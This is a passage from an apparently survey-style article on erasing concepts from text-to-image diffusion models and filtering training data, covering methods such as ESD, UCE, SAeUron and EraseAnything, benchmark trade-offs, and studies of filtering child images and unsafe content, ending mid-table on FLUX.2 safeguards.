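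Someone also has to decide where the concept ends. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch's related style. If the model keeps Munch's style, it probably also keeps much of what it needs to imitate Van Gogh. Even a model that had never seen a Van Gogh might produce something close when given the right signal.

Tests of relearning speed need the same baseline, and their results also depend on the data used for retraining. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* found that in small networks, training on the erased clause alone easily restored it after every erasure technique tested. But after one technique based on distillation, training on the full dataset restored the clause only with difficulty, even though the dataset included it. A tester who used only the full dataset might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

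## 2024 to 2026: damage to other images, and more selective erasure

Researchers usually check an erased model for side effects with FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions, but most of those captions have little to do with the erased concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Text Prompts* that such scores miss damage to the concepts most at risk, which share a shape or a setting with the target. In their example, a method that learns from pictures of guns can pick up the general shape or the pose of the person holding one, and the model may then draw cameras badly too. Methods that work only from text tend to erase too little and leave synonyms in place, as UCE did with "car" after erasing "automobile".

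Erasure can also make a model worse at combining things in one picture, even when none of them is related to the target.

### Composition after erasing nudity

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with nudity removed by a different method or setting. The original model could draw "a green banana and a brown dog", one of the test prompts, but several of the erased models left out one of the two objects or gave one the wrong color.

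The researchers measured erasure on 200 I2P prompts that always produced nudity in the original model. They measured composition with T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose prompts specify colors, textures, positions and numbers of objects. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the 200 prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and scored how well the new images matched the rewritten prompts. The table shows some of the results, with changes relative to the original model. SPM inserts small adapters that block the concept, and ACE is another erasure method.

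| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign (milder version) | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
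| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −80.6% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

EraseDiff tied for first place on erasure alone but came last on composition, because it tended to put a generic figure in the middle of the picture regardless of the prompt. SalUn and Scissorhands often returned repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. FID would have revealed the worst failures but not AdvUnlearn's, because AdvUnlearn and ResAlign have almost identical FID scores.

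Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that effective erasure consistently harms composition. But ACE and the milder version of ResAlign are exceptions in the team's own results, so the harm isn't inevitable, at least when users type ordinary prompts. Both methods still did worse on the rewritten prompts, which are much closer to the erased concept.

A second benchmark, GenEval, checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. With ESD, the share of correct images hardly changed for single objects (92.5% to 90.3%), but it fell from 35.1% to 24.0% for pairs of objects and from 28.1% to 20.9% for prompts that specified a number. With UCE, the share for pairs fell to 26.8%, although its average on the other benchmark had risen slightly. AdvUnlearn's overall GenEval score fell by only 10%, less than MACE's, so estimates of the damage depend heavily on the prompts. The results for object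 position mean little, because the original model got only about 3% of those prompts right.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) also scores "pinpoint-ness", or how well a model still draws concepts close to the target. In its test of sexual and other unsafe content, Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD and MACE all reduced the share of images showing the target from 65% to about 34%. Safe Latent Diffusion had a pinpoint-ness score of 0.527, compared with 0.589 for the original model, while ESD and MACE scored only 0.127 and 0.126. Receler did better than ESD and MACE on both measures, with the target in 27% of images and a pinpoint-ness of 0.306. UCE kept a score of 0.550 but left the target in 60% of images. These gaps are much larger than the variation between five repeated runs.

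UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark, covers 50 styles and 20 objects. After each erasure, classifiers measure how often the target has disappeared, how often the model still draws other concepts of the same type, and how often it still draws concepts of the other type. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) reports the benchmark's results for nine earlier methods. UCE removed objects most often, 94% of the time, but the model then drew other objects correctly in only 39% of images and styles in 35%, which gave UCE the worst average. SalUn had the best average. It removed objects 87% of the time, and the model still drew other objects correctly in 96% of images and styles in nearly all.

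This nearly reverses the nudity results, where UCE preserved composition and SalUn ruined it. One possible reason is that SalUn keeps training on images of the retained concepts, which helps most when the test covers the same concepts. UCE's results depend on how many concepts the developer lists for protection. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to erasing a different concept.

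### Protecting the concepts that change most

A developer can't protect every concept during training, so many methods protect a neutral one, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt, in the hope that this will preserve the others. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) tested this by generating 200 images per concept before and after erasure and comparing their CLIP scores. Removing nudity made images of "women", "men" and "person" noticeably worse but hardly affected "bamboo" or "a photo". Removing garbage trucks worsened images of boats, cars and buses.

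This explains why protecting a neutral concept does little to protect others. Suppose an edit shifts the model's noise estimate by 0.3 for "person" and by 0.01 for "a photo". A penalty on the squared change would be 0.09 for "person" but only 0.0001 for "a photo". Because the penalty on "a photo" is already almost zero, reducing it further does little to repair the damage to "person".

The researchers' method, adversarial preservation, looks for the concept that most needs protecting at each point in training:

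loss = erasing loss + λ × change in the most disturbed concept

Before each update, the program searches the text encoder's vocabulary for the word whose noise estimate differs most from the original model's. It then adjusts the weights to erase the target while moving that word's estimate back toward the original. The search must be limited to real words, because when the researchers let it range over all possible embeddings, it soon drifted from a garbage truck to a plain background in the truck's color.

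The independent comparison by Komaei Koma and colleagues supports the idea. Adversarial preservation removed nudity from 93.0% of images, the same share as ESD, but lost less on composition (6.7% versus 10.5% for ESD) and on the rewritten prompts (2.9% versus 9.2%).

### Redirecting to a close concept

The same research group then studied which anchor a developer should choose. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) assembled 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time and, after each erasure, generated 500 images of each of the 25 concepts to see which concepts a classifier still recognized.

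Redirecting "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to an empty prompt removed it completely and also damaged the other dog breeds. Most concepts in the other groups were unaffected, but images of oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn those two correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model already draws unreliably seem to be especially easy to damage.

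The researchers then tried seven anchors for the same target. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, because the model kept drawing much the same thing. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best choice in all five groups was a close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

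The two-dimensional example of a closed-form edit suggests why. There, the edit moves any unlisted concept by the distance between the target and its anchor, multiplied by the concept's overlap with the target. A concept with no overlap doesn't move, which fits the finding that most damage is local. The neighbor at (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8, so it moved 1.13 when the anchor was at (0, 1), which is 1.41 from the target. It would move 0.72 with an anchor at (0.6, 0.8), which is only 0.89 from the target.

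Bui and colleagues automated the choice of anchor with a search for the anchor, or mixture of a few anchors, that maximizes the erasing loss plus the change in the anchor itself. The erasing loss is large for anchors that look different from the target, which rules out synonyms. The change is largest for concepts that are mostly close relatives of the target.

This works well for dogs and trucks, but closely related concepts aren't always harmless. The nearest concept to a celebrity may be another real person, and those nearest to nudity may be almost as explicit. A developer would still need to check the program's choices.

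### Changing fewer steps

Another way to limit damage is to train on only some of the denoising steps. In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reasoned that the early steps set an image's layout and the later ones add the details that identify a concept. Training ESD on only the first 70% of the steps gave an FID of 69.7, compared with 15.4 for ordinary ESD. Training on only the last 70% gave an FID of 15.2 and took about a fifth less time.

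The erasure was slightly weaker, though. It succeeded on 85.9% of ordinary prompts instead of 88.2%, and a text probe recovered the concept in 80.9% of cases instead of 73.7%. When the model was trained on the early steps, the probe succeeded only 57.7% of the time, although general damage to the model may partly explain that.

### SAeUron: switching off features

Neurons in an image network usually respond to several concepts at once, so changing one neuron can affect unrelated pictures. Cywiński and Deja tried to avoid this with sparse autoencoders, whose features are more specific. Their method, SAeUron, does not change the model's weights.

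To prepare, they ran a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 81,600 prompts and recorded the activity in two cross-attention blocks at every denoising step. They trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects. Each learned to rebuild the recorded activity as a sum of a few active features. To find the ones that belong to a concept, the program gives every feature a score:

score = its share of total activity on images with the concept − its share on other images

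A feature that accounts for 4% of the activity on pictures of butterflies and 0.1% on other pictures scores 0.039. Most features score close to zero, and the researchers needed only about two features per object.

While the model generates an image, the autoencoder splits the block's activity into features. Wherever a chosen feature is more active than its average, the program replaces its value with a negative one. With the setting for styles, it multiplies the current value by the feature's average on images of the concept and reverses the sign, so a value of 3 and an average of 2 give −6. The program then adds the features back together, along with anything the autoencoder missed, and passes the result to the next block. The negative value pushes the image away from the concept, much as reversed guidance does.

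On UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods for erasing styles. It removed 96.8% of targeted styles and kept 98.7% of other styles and 98.1% of objects. For erasing objects, it came second to SalUn, removing 84.2% of targeted objects and keeping 90.1% of other objects but only 76.8% of styles. The autoencoder's training prompts covered all of the benchmark's styles and objects, which probably helped. SAeUron could also remove some concepts that the autoencoder had never seen, but less reliably.

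Later researchers tried to tie features more closely to concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes autoencoders trained with concept labels, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training goal that separates the features of different concepts.

### Concept Acupuncturist: building the correction into the weights

SAeUron has to run for every image, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. Cywiński and Deja measured a slowdown of about 10%. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured 73.3% on SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that makes an image in one to four steps. At their assumed price of $4 an hour for a graphics card, the slowdown would add about $560 per million images.

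The autoencoder is used only to produce training examples. The program first finds the cross-attention block most strongly linked to the concept, then runs a small set of prompts and saves the block's inputs and outputs. The autoencoder splits each output into features, the program suppresses those linked to the concept, and the autoencoder turns the rest back into a corrected output. Fine-tuning then teaches the block to produce the corrected output from the original input. The developer can discard the autoencoder afterwards, and the finished model runs at its normal speed.

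Training one block on saved examples also avoids generating images during fine-tuning, which cut computation by 46.4%. On four concepts in SDXL-Turbo, the method's average erasure success rate was 36.34 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. Xiahou and colleagues report that it preserved image quality and unrelated concepts well. However, it leaves the rest of the network unchanged, as do several methods whose erased concepts reappeared under stronger probes.

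### VisualErase: learning from edited pairs

Most erasure methods change how the model responds to a concept's name. VisualErase, from Xiang and colleagues, instead trains the model on pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, that otherwise differ as little as possible. For nudity, image-editing software added clothes to 109 pictures and left the person, pose and background unchanged. For Taylor Swift, it replaced the face in 50 pictures with an invented one. For Van Gogh, it turned 100 paintings into realistic scenes with the same layout, making ten versions of each.

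The program adds noise to the original picture and calculates which noise estimate would lead to the edited one:

target = (noisy original − √a × edited image) / √(1 − a)

Suppose one coordinate is 1.0 in the original image and 0.4 in the edited image, the noise is 0.5, and a is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict 0.5, which recovers the original 1.0. The new target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.3. Removing that much noise gives (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3) / 0.8 = 0.4, the value in the edited image.

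The model learns to produce this output both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters because the model can bring a concept back from a half-finished picture without any text. Another loss keeps the model's estimates on the edited images close to the original model's, so these images also serve as examples of what to preserve.

After the researchers erased Van Gogh, none of seven probes recovered his style. One probe, which uses an inverted picture and no text, had recovered it in 46% of cases after erasure with STEREO and 60% after erasure with ESD. FID was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.8 for STEREO, and the CLIP score fell only from 26.6 to 26.5. The highest recovery rate was 8% for Taylor Swift and, under the researchers' own stricter check, 0.1% for nudity.

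These are excellent results for single concepts, but the quality scores are based on COCO photographs, so they don't measure whether a model trained to turn Van Gogh's paintings into realistic scenes, even without a prompt, can still produce images in Monet's style. A developer would also need suitable pairs for every concept, and these are harder to make for something like violence than for a shirtless person.

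### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

Nearly all of this research used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or its close relatives, which have separate cross-attention layers for text. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both from 2024, are transformers that combine words and image patches into a single sequence and process them in the same attention layers. UCE, MACE and ESD-x work by changing the cross-attention layers, so they have no obvious place to make their changes in the newer models.

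The training target has changed as well. These models use flow matching, which blends image and noise along a straight line:

noisy image = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the network estimates the velocity (noise minus image) instead of the noise alone. This is a smaller obstacle for erasure, because ESD's target needs only the difference between estimates with and without the concept's name, and the formula works the same way for velocities.

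FLUX also relies on T5, a text encoder designed for whole sentences. In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched T5's vocabulary of more than 30,000 words for the closest matches to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use word embeddings to find related concepts therefore can't rely on T5. Its output is also about 18 times as large as the older encoder's, which makes repeated searches computationally demanding.

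Gao and colleagues could remove an object from FLUX's images by setting the attention to its word to zero, but misspelling the word in the prompt brought the object back. Their method, EraseAnything, trains a small adapter by alternating between two tasks. The first applies ESD's loss to the velocities FLUX predicts and penalizes attention to the target's name. The second preserves unrelated concepts, which are chosen by a separate language model because T5 can't select them.

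Erasing a concept and preserving other images can require conflicting changes to the weights. A successor, *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), removes the conflicting part of each update. Suppose the update that best erases the concept is (2, 0), and the one that best preserves other images is (−1, 1). The first partly undoes the second, so the method adds them to get (1, 1), which still makes progress on erasure but, for a small step, doesn't affect the other images. In practice, the method allows a little damage so that training doesn't stall.

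They compared the two methods with versions of the older ones adapted for FLUX, counting exposed body parts on the full set of I2P prompts:

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 22.37 | 29.13 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
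| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |

ESD-x, which depends on cross-attention, had very little effect. UCE removed the most nudity but did the most harm to ordinary images. AdvUnlearn came close to the specialized methods, so older techniques can still be useful on FLUX. Double projections had already worked well there on objects. No result matched ESD-u's original 83% reduction on Stable Diffusion 1.4. EraseAnything++ achieved a 70% reduction, and a text probe still recovered nudity in 69% of cases. Fan and colleagues write that their method was the most resistant to every probe, but in their own results ESD-x did better on two of the four.

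Adapting the other methods to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 takes work. *GEM* (2026), which proposes another method for them, leaves Receler and STEREO out of its tests because the methods or their code didn't run on these models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, looked for published tests or official code for 22 earlier methods and found support for FLUX in five and for Stable Diffusion 3 in only one.

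Their own method, CeFlune, works on the network's linear modules, the matrix multiplications that both designs contain in large numbers, so it does not depend on where text enters the network. It runs the model once with a prompt for the concept and once with an empty prompt, and compares each module's output over the whole generation process. It then fine-tunes only the modules that respond to the concept, moving their output for the concept's prompt toward their original output for the empty prompt.

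Li and colleagues tested six concepts and compared CeFlune with 15 other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11 on Stable Diffusion 3. They report that CeFlune balanced erasure and image quality well on both models, and had the lowest average recovery rate across five probes. However, they presumably had to adapt most of the 11 methods to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves, and a competitor's adaptation may not show a method at its best.

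## 2024 to 2026: models trained from scratch without the concept

All the erasure methods above start from a model that has already learned the concept. A developer who knows in advance what to exclude can instead remove those pictures from the dataset and train a model from scratch on the rest. Researchers in data unlearning often call this kind of retraining the "gold standard", and writers on image safety have borrowed the term. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, keep it in quotation marks because retraining determines only which examples a model learns from. It doesn't guarantee that the model can't draw the excluded concept, since a good image model also produces things that no training picture shows.

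Stable Diffusion 2.0 was a poor test of filtering because its makers also changed the text encoder. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups trained models from scratch under better-controlled conditions.

### Combinations the model never saw

A model can sometimes draw a filtered concept by assembling it from parts that stayed in the data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) demonstrated this with simple synthetic images. The ability appeared suddenly during training because it requires several skills at once. If the model gets shape, color and size each right half the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 12.5% of images (0.5³). If it gets each right 90% of the time, that rises to 73%.

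The same thing happens with faces. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained models on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair color, and smiling or not smiling. A diffusion model could also draw combinations it had never seen, such as an unsmiling man with blond hair. A different kind of model, which builds images from a fixed list of pieces, produced badly distorted faces. In tests with synthetic shapes, the diffusion model failed on several unseen combinations when the researchers randomly left out a tenth of the labels during training.

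Diffusion models are much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained one on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew the sizes in between almost perfectly and managed radii of up to 24 pixels, but it failed at 27 pixels and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images didn't help. When the task was to combine attributes such as color and shape, the number of different combinations in the data mattered more than the number of images.

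A model can therefore still generate a barred combination after every picture of it has been removed, if both of its parts remain in the training data. To prevent this, the developer has to remove every picture of at least one part, including the harmless ones. GLIDE is the extreme case, since it was trained without any pictures of people.

### Filtering out images of children

Child sexual abuse material is the most serious example. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two, even if its data contained no abuse images. The child-safety organization Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human therefore recommend, among other measures, removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow their recommendations.

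Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well such filtering works. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like the abuse material, it combines a concept that the filter removes with one that stays in the data.

The researchers first compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children from the image, the caption or both. On about 10,000 hand-labeled pictures of people, the best detector found 93.9% of the images of children but wrongly flagged 35% of the others. On the whole dataset, it removed 27.2% of the images. Only about 7% of the dataset showed children, so roughly three-quarters of the removed pictures had no child in them.

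A filter with a fixed miss rate leaves more images behind as the dataset grows. If 7% of 2 billion images show children, a detector that misses 6.1% of those 140 million images would leave about 8.5 million. The same detector left about 9,800 in the dataset of 2.3 million images that the researchers filtered. Checking 2 billion images at 0.17 seconds each would also take one graphics card almost 11 years.

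The researchers then trained two matched pairs of models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design. One pair used CC3M, which has 2.3 million images, and the other used LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million images containing faces. Within each pair, one model was trained on all the images and the other on the filtered set. Everything else was the same, including the starting weights, image order and random noise. People recruited online judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

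The raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed the stand-in. To measure how difficult it was to get one, the researchers used the chance of at least one success in n attempts:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With the filtered CC3M model, the chance of at least one success reached 95% after 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate r of about 22% for a single attempt. With the filtered LAION-Face model, it reached 95% after 9 attempts. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the German research center CISPA, Koltermann (2026) puts the added effort at up to about 10 attempts.

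The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked at least six years older, and many seemed to be teenagers. The number of attempts therefore understates the filter's effect, though the filter still fell far short of removing the concept. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering alone offers no protection in open-weight models, because further training can restore what the filter removed.

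Filtering also had unintended effects. Before filtering, the word "mother" often produced a woman with a baby. Afterward, the babies disappeared and the women looked older. The LAION-Face model became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because that dataset contains only images with faces, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. The CC3M model, whose training data also included playgrounds without people, was unaffected. An overall measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so it would not have revealed these effects.

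A filter with fewer false alarms prevented only some of the changes in the LAION-Face model, and it made the CC3M model worse at drawing playgrounds.

Creţu and colleagues chose glasses as a stand-in for abuse material because glasses can change how recognizable a person is as a child. They acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that a model's ability to draw glasses may not match its ability to draw abuse material. They can't lawfully check this, so the 12 attempts are evidence about filtering in general rather than an estimate for abuse material.

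### Dataset size and the pictures a filter misses

The models in this study were also small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues argue that larger datasets would make generation easier, because more images of children would remain after filtering and the models would generalize better. They point to the drop from 12 attempts to 9 with the larger dataset, LAION-Face. But their detector worked less well on that dataset, finding only 87.3% of the images of children. About 2% of the filtered images still showed children, compared with 0.6% for CC3M. This higher share could explain the drop without any effect of dataset size.

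Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, separated the effect of the number of unwanted pictures from the effect of their share of the dataset. They trained the same model on datasets with different amounts of unsafe content, such as violence, nudity and weapons. They then ran a classifier on 10,000 images from each model, 9,000 of them generated from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

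| Training images | Unsafe training images | Share of dataset | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The two datasets with a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures gave nearly the same result, although one had eight times as many of them. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats. At a 1.2% share, about 310,000 of those images are unsafe whatever the size of the dataset, because each picture is repeated more often when the dataset is smaller.

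This weakens the argument from the 8.5 million leftover images. They would make up about 0.6% of the filtered dataset, the same share as the 9,800 in CC3M. In a separate run with unsafe pictures at 0.6%, doubling the training steps raised the unsafe output only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Tripling the size of the model left the rate for the fully filtered dataset almost unchanged, at 16.3%. However, these experiments stopped at about 8 million images, and a model trained on billions may be better at combining concepts.

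A model can learn to imitate a particular person or style from a minute share of its training data. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) compared how often faces and art styles appear in Stable Diffusion's training data with how well the models imitate them. Recognizable imitation began at about 200 to 600 images. In a dataset of 2.3 billion, 600 images are one in nearly 4 million. The researchers counted 213,000 images of Van Gogh's style, so a filter that missed 6.1% of them would leave about 13,000, far more than the models seem to need. Training a new model for every possible count would have cost too much, so the researchers compared different faces and styles instead, and their estimate assumes that these are about equally easy to learn.

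The model in the first row of the table produced unsafe images in 16.6% of cases, even though its training data had been filtered to remove them. The filter missed some, but too few to account for the result. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. A text encoder trained to suppress unsafe content reduced it to 9.6%.

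The researchers suspect that the model was combining parts of safe pictures. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the experiments on composition and the differences between types of content. The model's output of nudity and sexual content depended strongly on the share of unsafe training images, while its output of hateful content and self-harm showed no clear relationship to that share. A model may need training images of nudity to generate it, but it can combine ordinary people and objects into a humiliating scene.

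### Opt-In Art

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) removed a much broader concept, art itself. They wanted to know whether a model trained only on photographs could pick up a painter's style from a few examples. If it could, artists might choose whether to contribute their work, instead of finding it in a web dataset.

The researchers started with SA-1B, a collection of photographs, and removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture". They then used CLIP to find and remove other images that matched such terms, which left 9.11 million. In a manual check of 10,000 images, the share containing any kind of art had fallen from 3.15% to about 0.7%. The remaining art was mostly sculptures, logos and installation art, with no paintings. A sample of that size could still miss paintings in up to 0.03% of the dataset, or about 2,700 images.

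The text encoder was another possible source of knowledge about art. Stable Diffusion's encoder learned from pictures as well as captions, so Ren and colleagues replaced it with BERT, a language model trained only on text. They also trained the image-compression network from scratch. The exclusion was therefore much stricter than in Stable Diffusion 2.0 or the study of child images, which both used encoders that had already learned from other pictures.

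The resulting model was close to one that had never learned the concept, a comparison missing from most recovery tests. The researchers tried to bring out Van Gogh's style by fitting an embedding to his paintings, which worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not with their model. An embedding evidently can't supply the whole style, so when one restores a style in an erased model, the model has probably kept some of it. The test covered only one painter, and the researchers showed sample pictures instead of measuring a success rate.

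To teach the model painters' styles, they trained an adapter for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings by each, or about 22 on average. The captions described what each painting showed and ended with a phrase that stood for the style. The loss has two parts:

loss = error on paintings with the style phrase + w × change in the model without the style phrase

The first part is the usual error in predicting noise. The second, weighted by w, compares the model with and without the adapter on captions that leave out the phrase. This second part pushes the adapter to link the brushwork and colors to the phrase instead of changing how the model draws every boat or river. Adding it raised an automatic style-similarity score from 0.14 to 0.29.

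In the user study, people saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. After removing unreliable participants, the researchers had 2,242 responses from 42 people. In 76.2% of comparisons, participants chose the new model's picture over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The comparison is uneven because only the new model had just been trained on a selection of the artist's paintings.

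A fairer comparison gave both models an adapter. They restyled existing pictures about equally well, which supports the claim that a model doesn't need earlier exposure to art. But participants chose the model trained on photographs in only 31.5% of comparisons with StyleAligned, a method that copies a style from a reference image using Stable Diffusion 1.4. When StyleAligned was applied to the model trained on photographs instead of Stable Diffusion, its style score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Knowledge of art evidently still helps methods that don't train the model on the new style.

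Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission. Kenny found the compositions of the generated images weak, but he recognized his style in them and expected others would too.

The experiment makes opt-in models look feasible, but it also weakens the case for filtering as a way to protect artists. Although removing art from the data prevents people from getting a style just by typing an artist's name, someone with a couple of dozen paintings can still teach the model that style, as the researchers acknowledge. The result also complicates tests of relearning, because if a model that has never seen art can learn a style this quickly, rapid relearning after erasure is weak evidence that the model had kept the style.

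### Filtering compared with erasure

*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering and erasure directly. The researchers used ImageNet, a collection of about a million labeled photographs, and permitted 131 classes of dogs and related animals while barring the other 869. They trained one model on all 1,000 classes and another on only the permitted ones. They then applied UCE, SPEED and a third editing method, ScaPre, to the first model.

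| Model | Permitted classes recognized | Barred classes recognized | FID on permitted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 82% | 67% | 7.92 |
| Trained on permitted classes only | 80% | 2% | 10.72 |
| UCE | 79% | 7% | 12.43 |
| SPEED | 82% | 24% | – |
| ScaPre | 66% | 30% | – |
| Detachable branch | 81% | 0% | 8.35 |

Filtering suppressed the barred classes better than any erasure method, and it preserved image quality better than UCE, the strongest of those methods. The test was unusually difficult for the erasure methods because they had to remove 869 concepts, which few developers would want to do. Filtering was easy because ImageNet already has a label for every picture, but nobody has such labels for billions of web images.

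The last row is the researchers' own method, which is meant to keep the lighting, materials and backgrounds in pictures of barred objects, since these could help the model draw other things. The method splits each caption in two and trains a separate branch of the attention layers on the part that names the barred concept. The developer removes this branch after training.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues illustrate the idea with handwritten digits. They permitted 0 to 4, barred 5 to 9, and included thick strokes only in the barred digits. After they removed the branch, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4 but none of the barred digits. Composition helps the developer here, because the model applies something it learned from barred pictures to permitted ones.

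The approach worked less well on CC12M, a web dataset in which the researchers restricted 11 categories covering about 38% of the images. When prompted for a restricted concept, the model trained on all the images drew it 56.4% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 5.9% and the detachable branch to 13.3%. A score for following permitted prompts fell from 84.2 to 79.3 with filtering and to 82.3 with the branch.

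Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they had removed only 1.2% of their data. The loss seems to depend on how much the filter removes and what else those pictures contain. It is greatest for concepts such as children, which appear in many kinds of ordinary scenes. Erasure can avoid removing whole pictures, but it may work poorly on the same concepts. A Princeton thesis, *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), found ESD and UCE much less effective at removing "child" than ordinary objects.

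If a model already exists, erasing a concept takes far less computation than training a new model without it. Gong and colleagues can edit a model in about three seconds, while training the photograph-only model, which was small, took 11,432 hours on A100 chips. But a developer who is about to train a model anyway only has to add the labeling, which took eight A100 chips nine days for LAION-Face. The developer also has to decide which concepts to leave out before training starts. If a living artist objects after the release, or a new public figure needs protection, erasure is the only practical way to change the weights.

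Filtering a concept out of the training data resists unusual inputs better than erasing it later, provided that the filter misses no pictures and the model can't assemble the concept from parts. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon introduced after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They got no picture of it from its name or from 20 descriptions, each tried five times. Many models still draw everyday objects from descriptions after those objects have been erased.

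Both approaches become less effective after further training. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe, every model produced more unsafe images. The rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% even for the model trained without any unsafe pictures. That model had no erased concept to recover, and the researchers suggest that the new pictures made it more capable and its images more realistic. Some of the resurgence in erased models may have the same cause, although a general improvement is unlikely to explain why the hundred celebrities erased with ESD became recognizable again.

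## 2026: what developers release and how released models behave

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes combining filtering with erasure for FLUX.2, a family of models that generate images from text and edit images that users upload. The company, whose founders include some of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, mainly wanted to prevent sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

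### How Black Forest Labs prepared FLUX.2

Before training, Black Forest Labs removed several kinds of nude and pornographic pictures from its data, partly because a model can combine lawful material into an unlawful picture. It also removed known child abuse images, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Creţu and colleagues had tested filtering out pictures of children. Filtering out sexual material instead should do less damage to the model's pictures of families and playgrounds.

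After training its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned them several times to suppress certain concepts in response to both typed prompts and uploaded pictures. The model card for *FLUX.2-dev*, the largest open-weight version, also lists measures that work outside the network.

| Measure | What it affects | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
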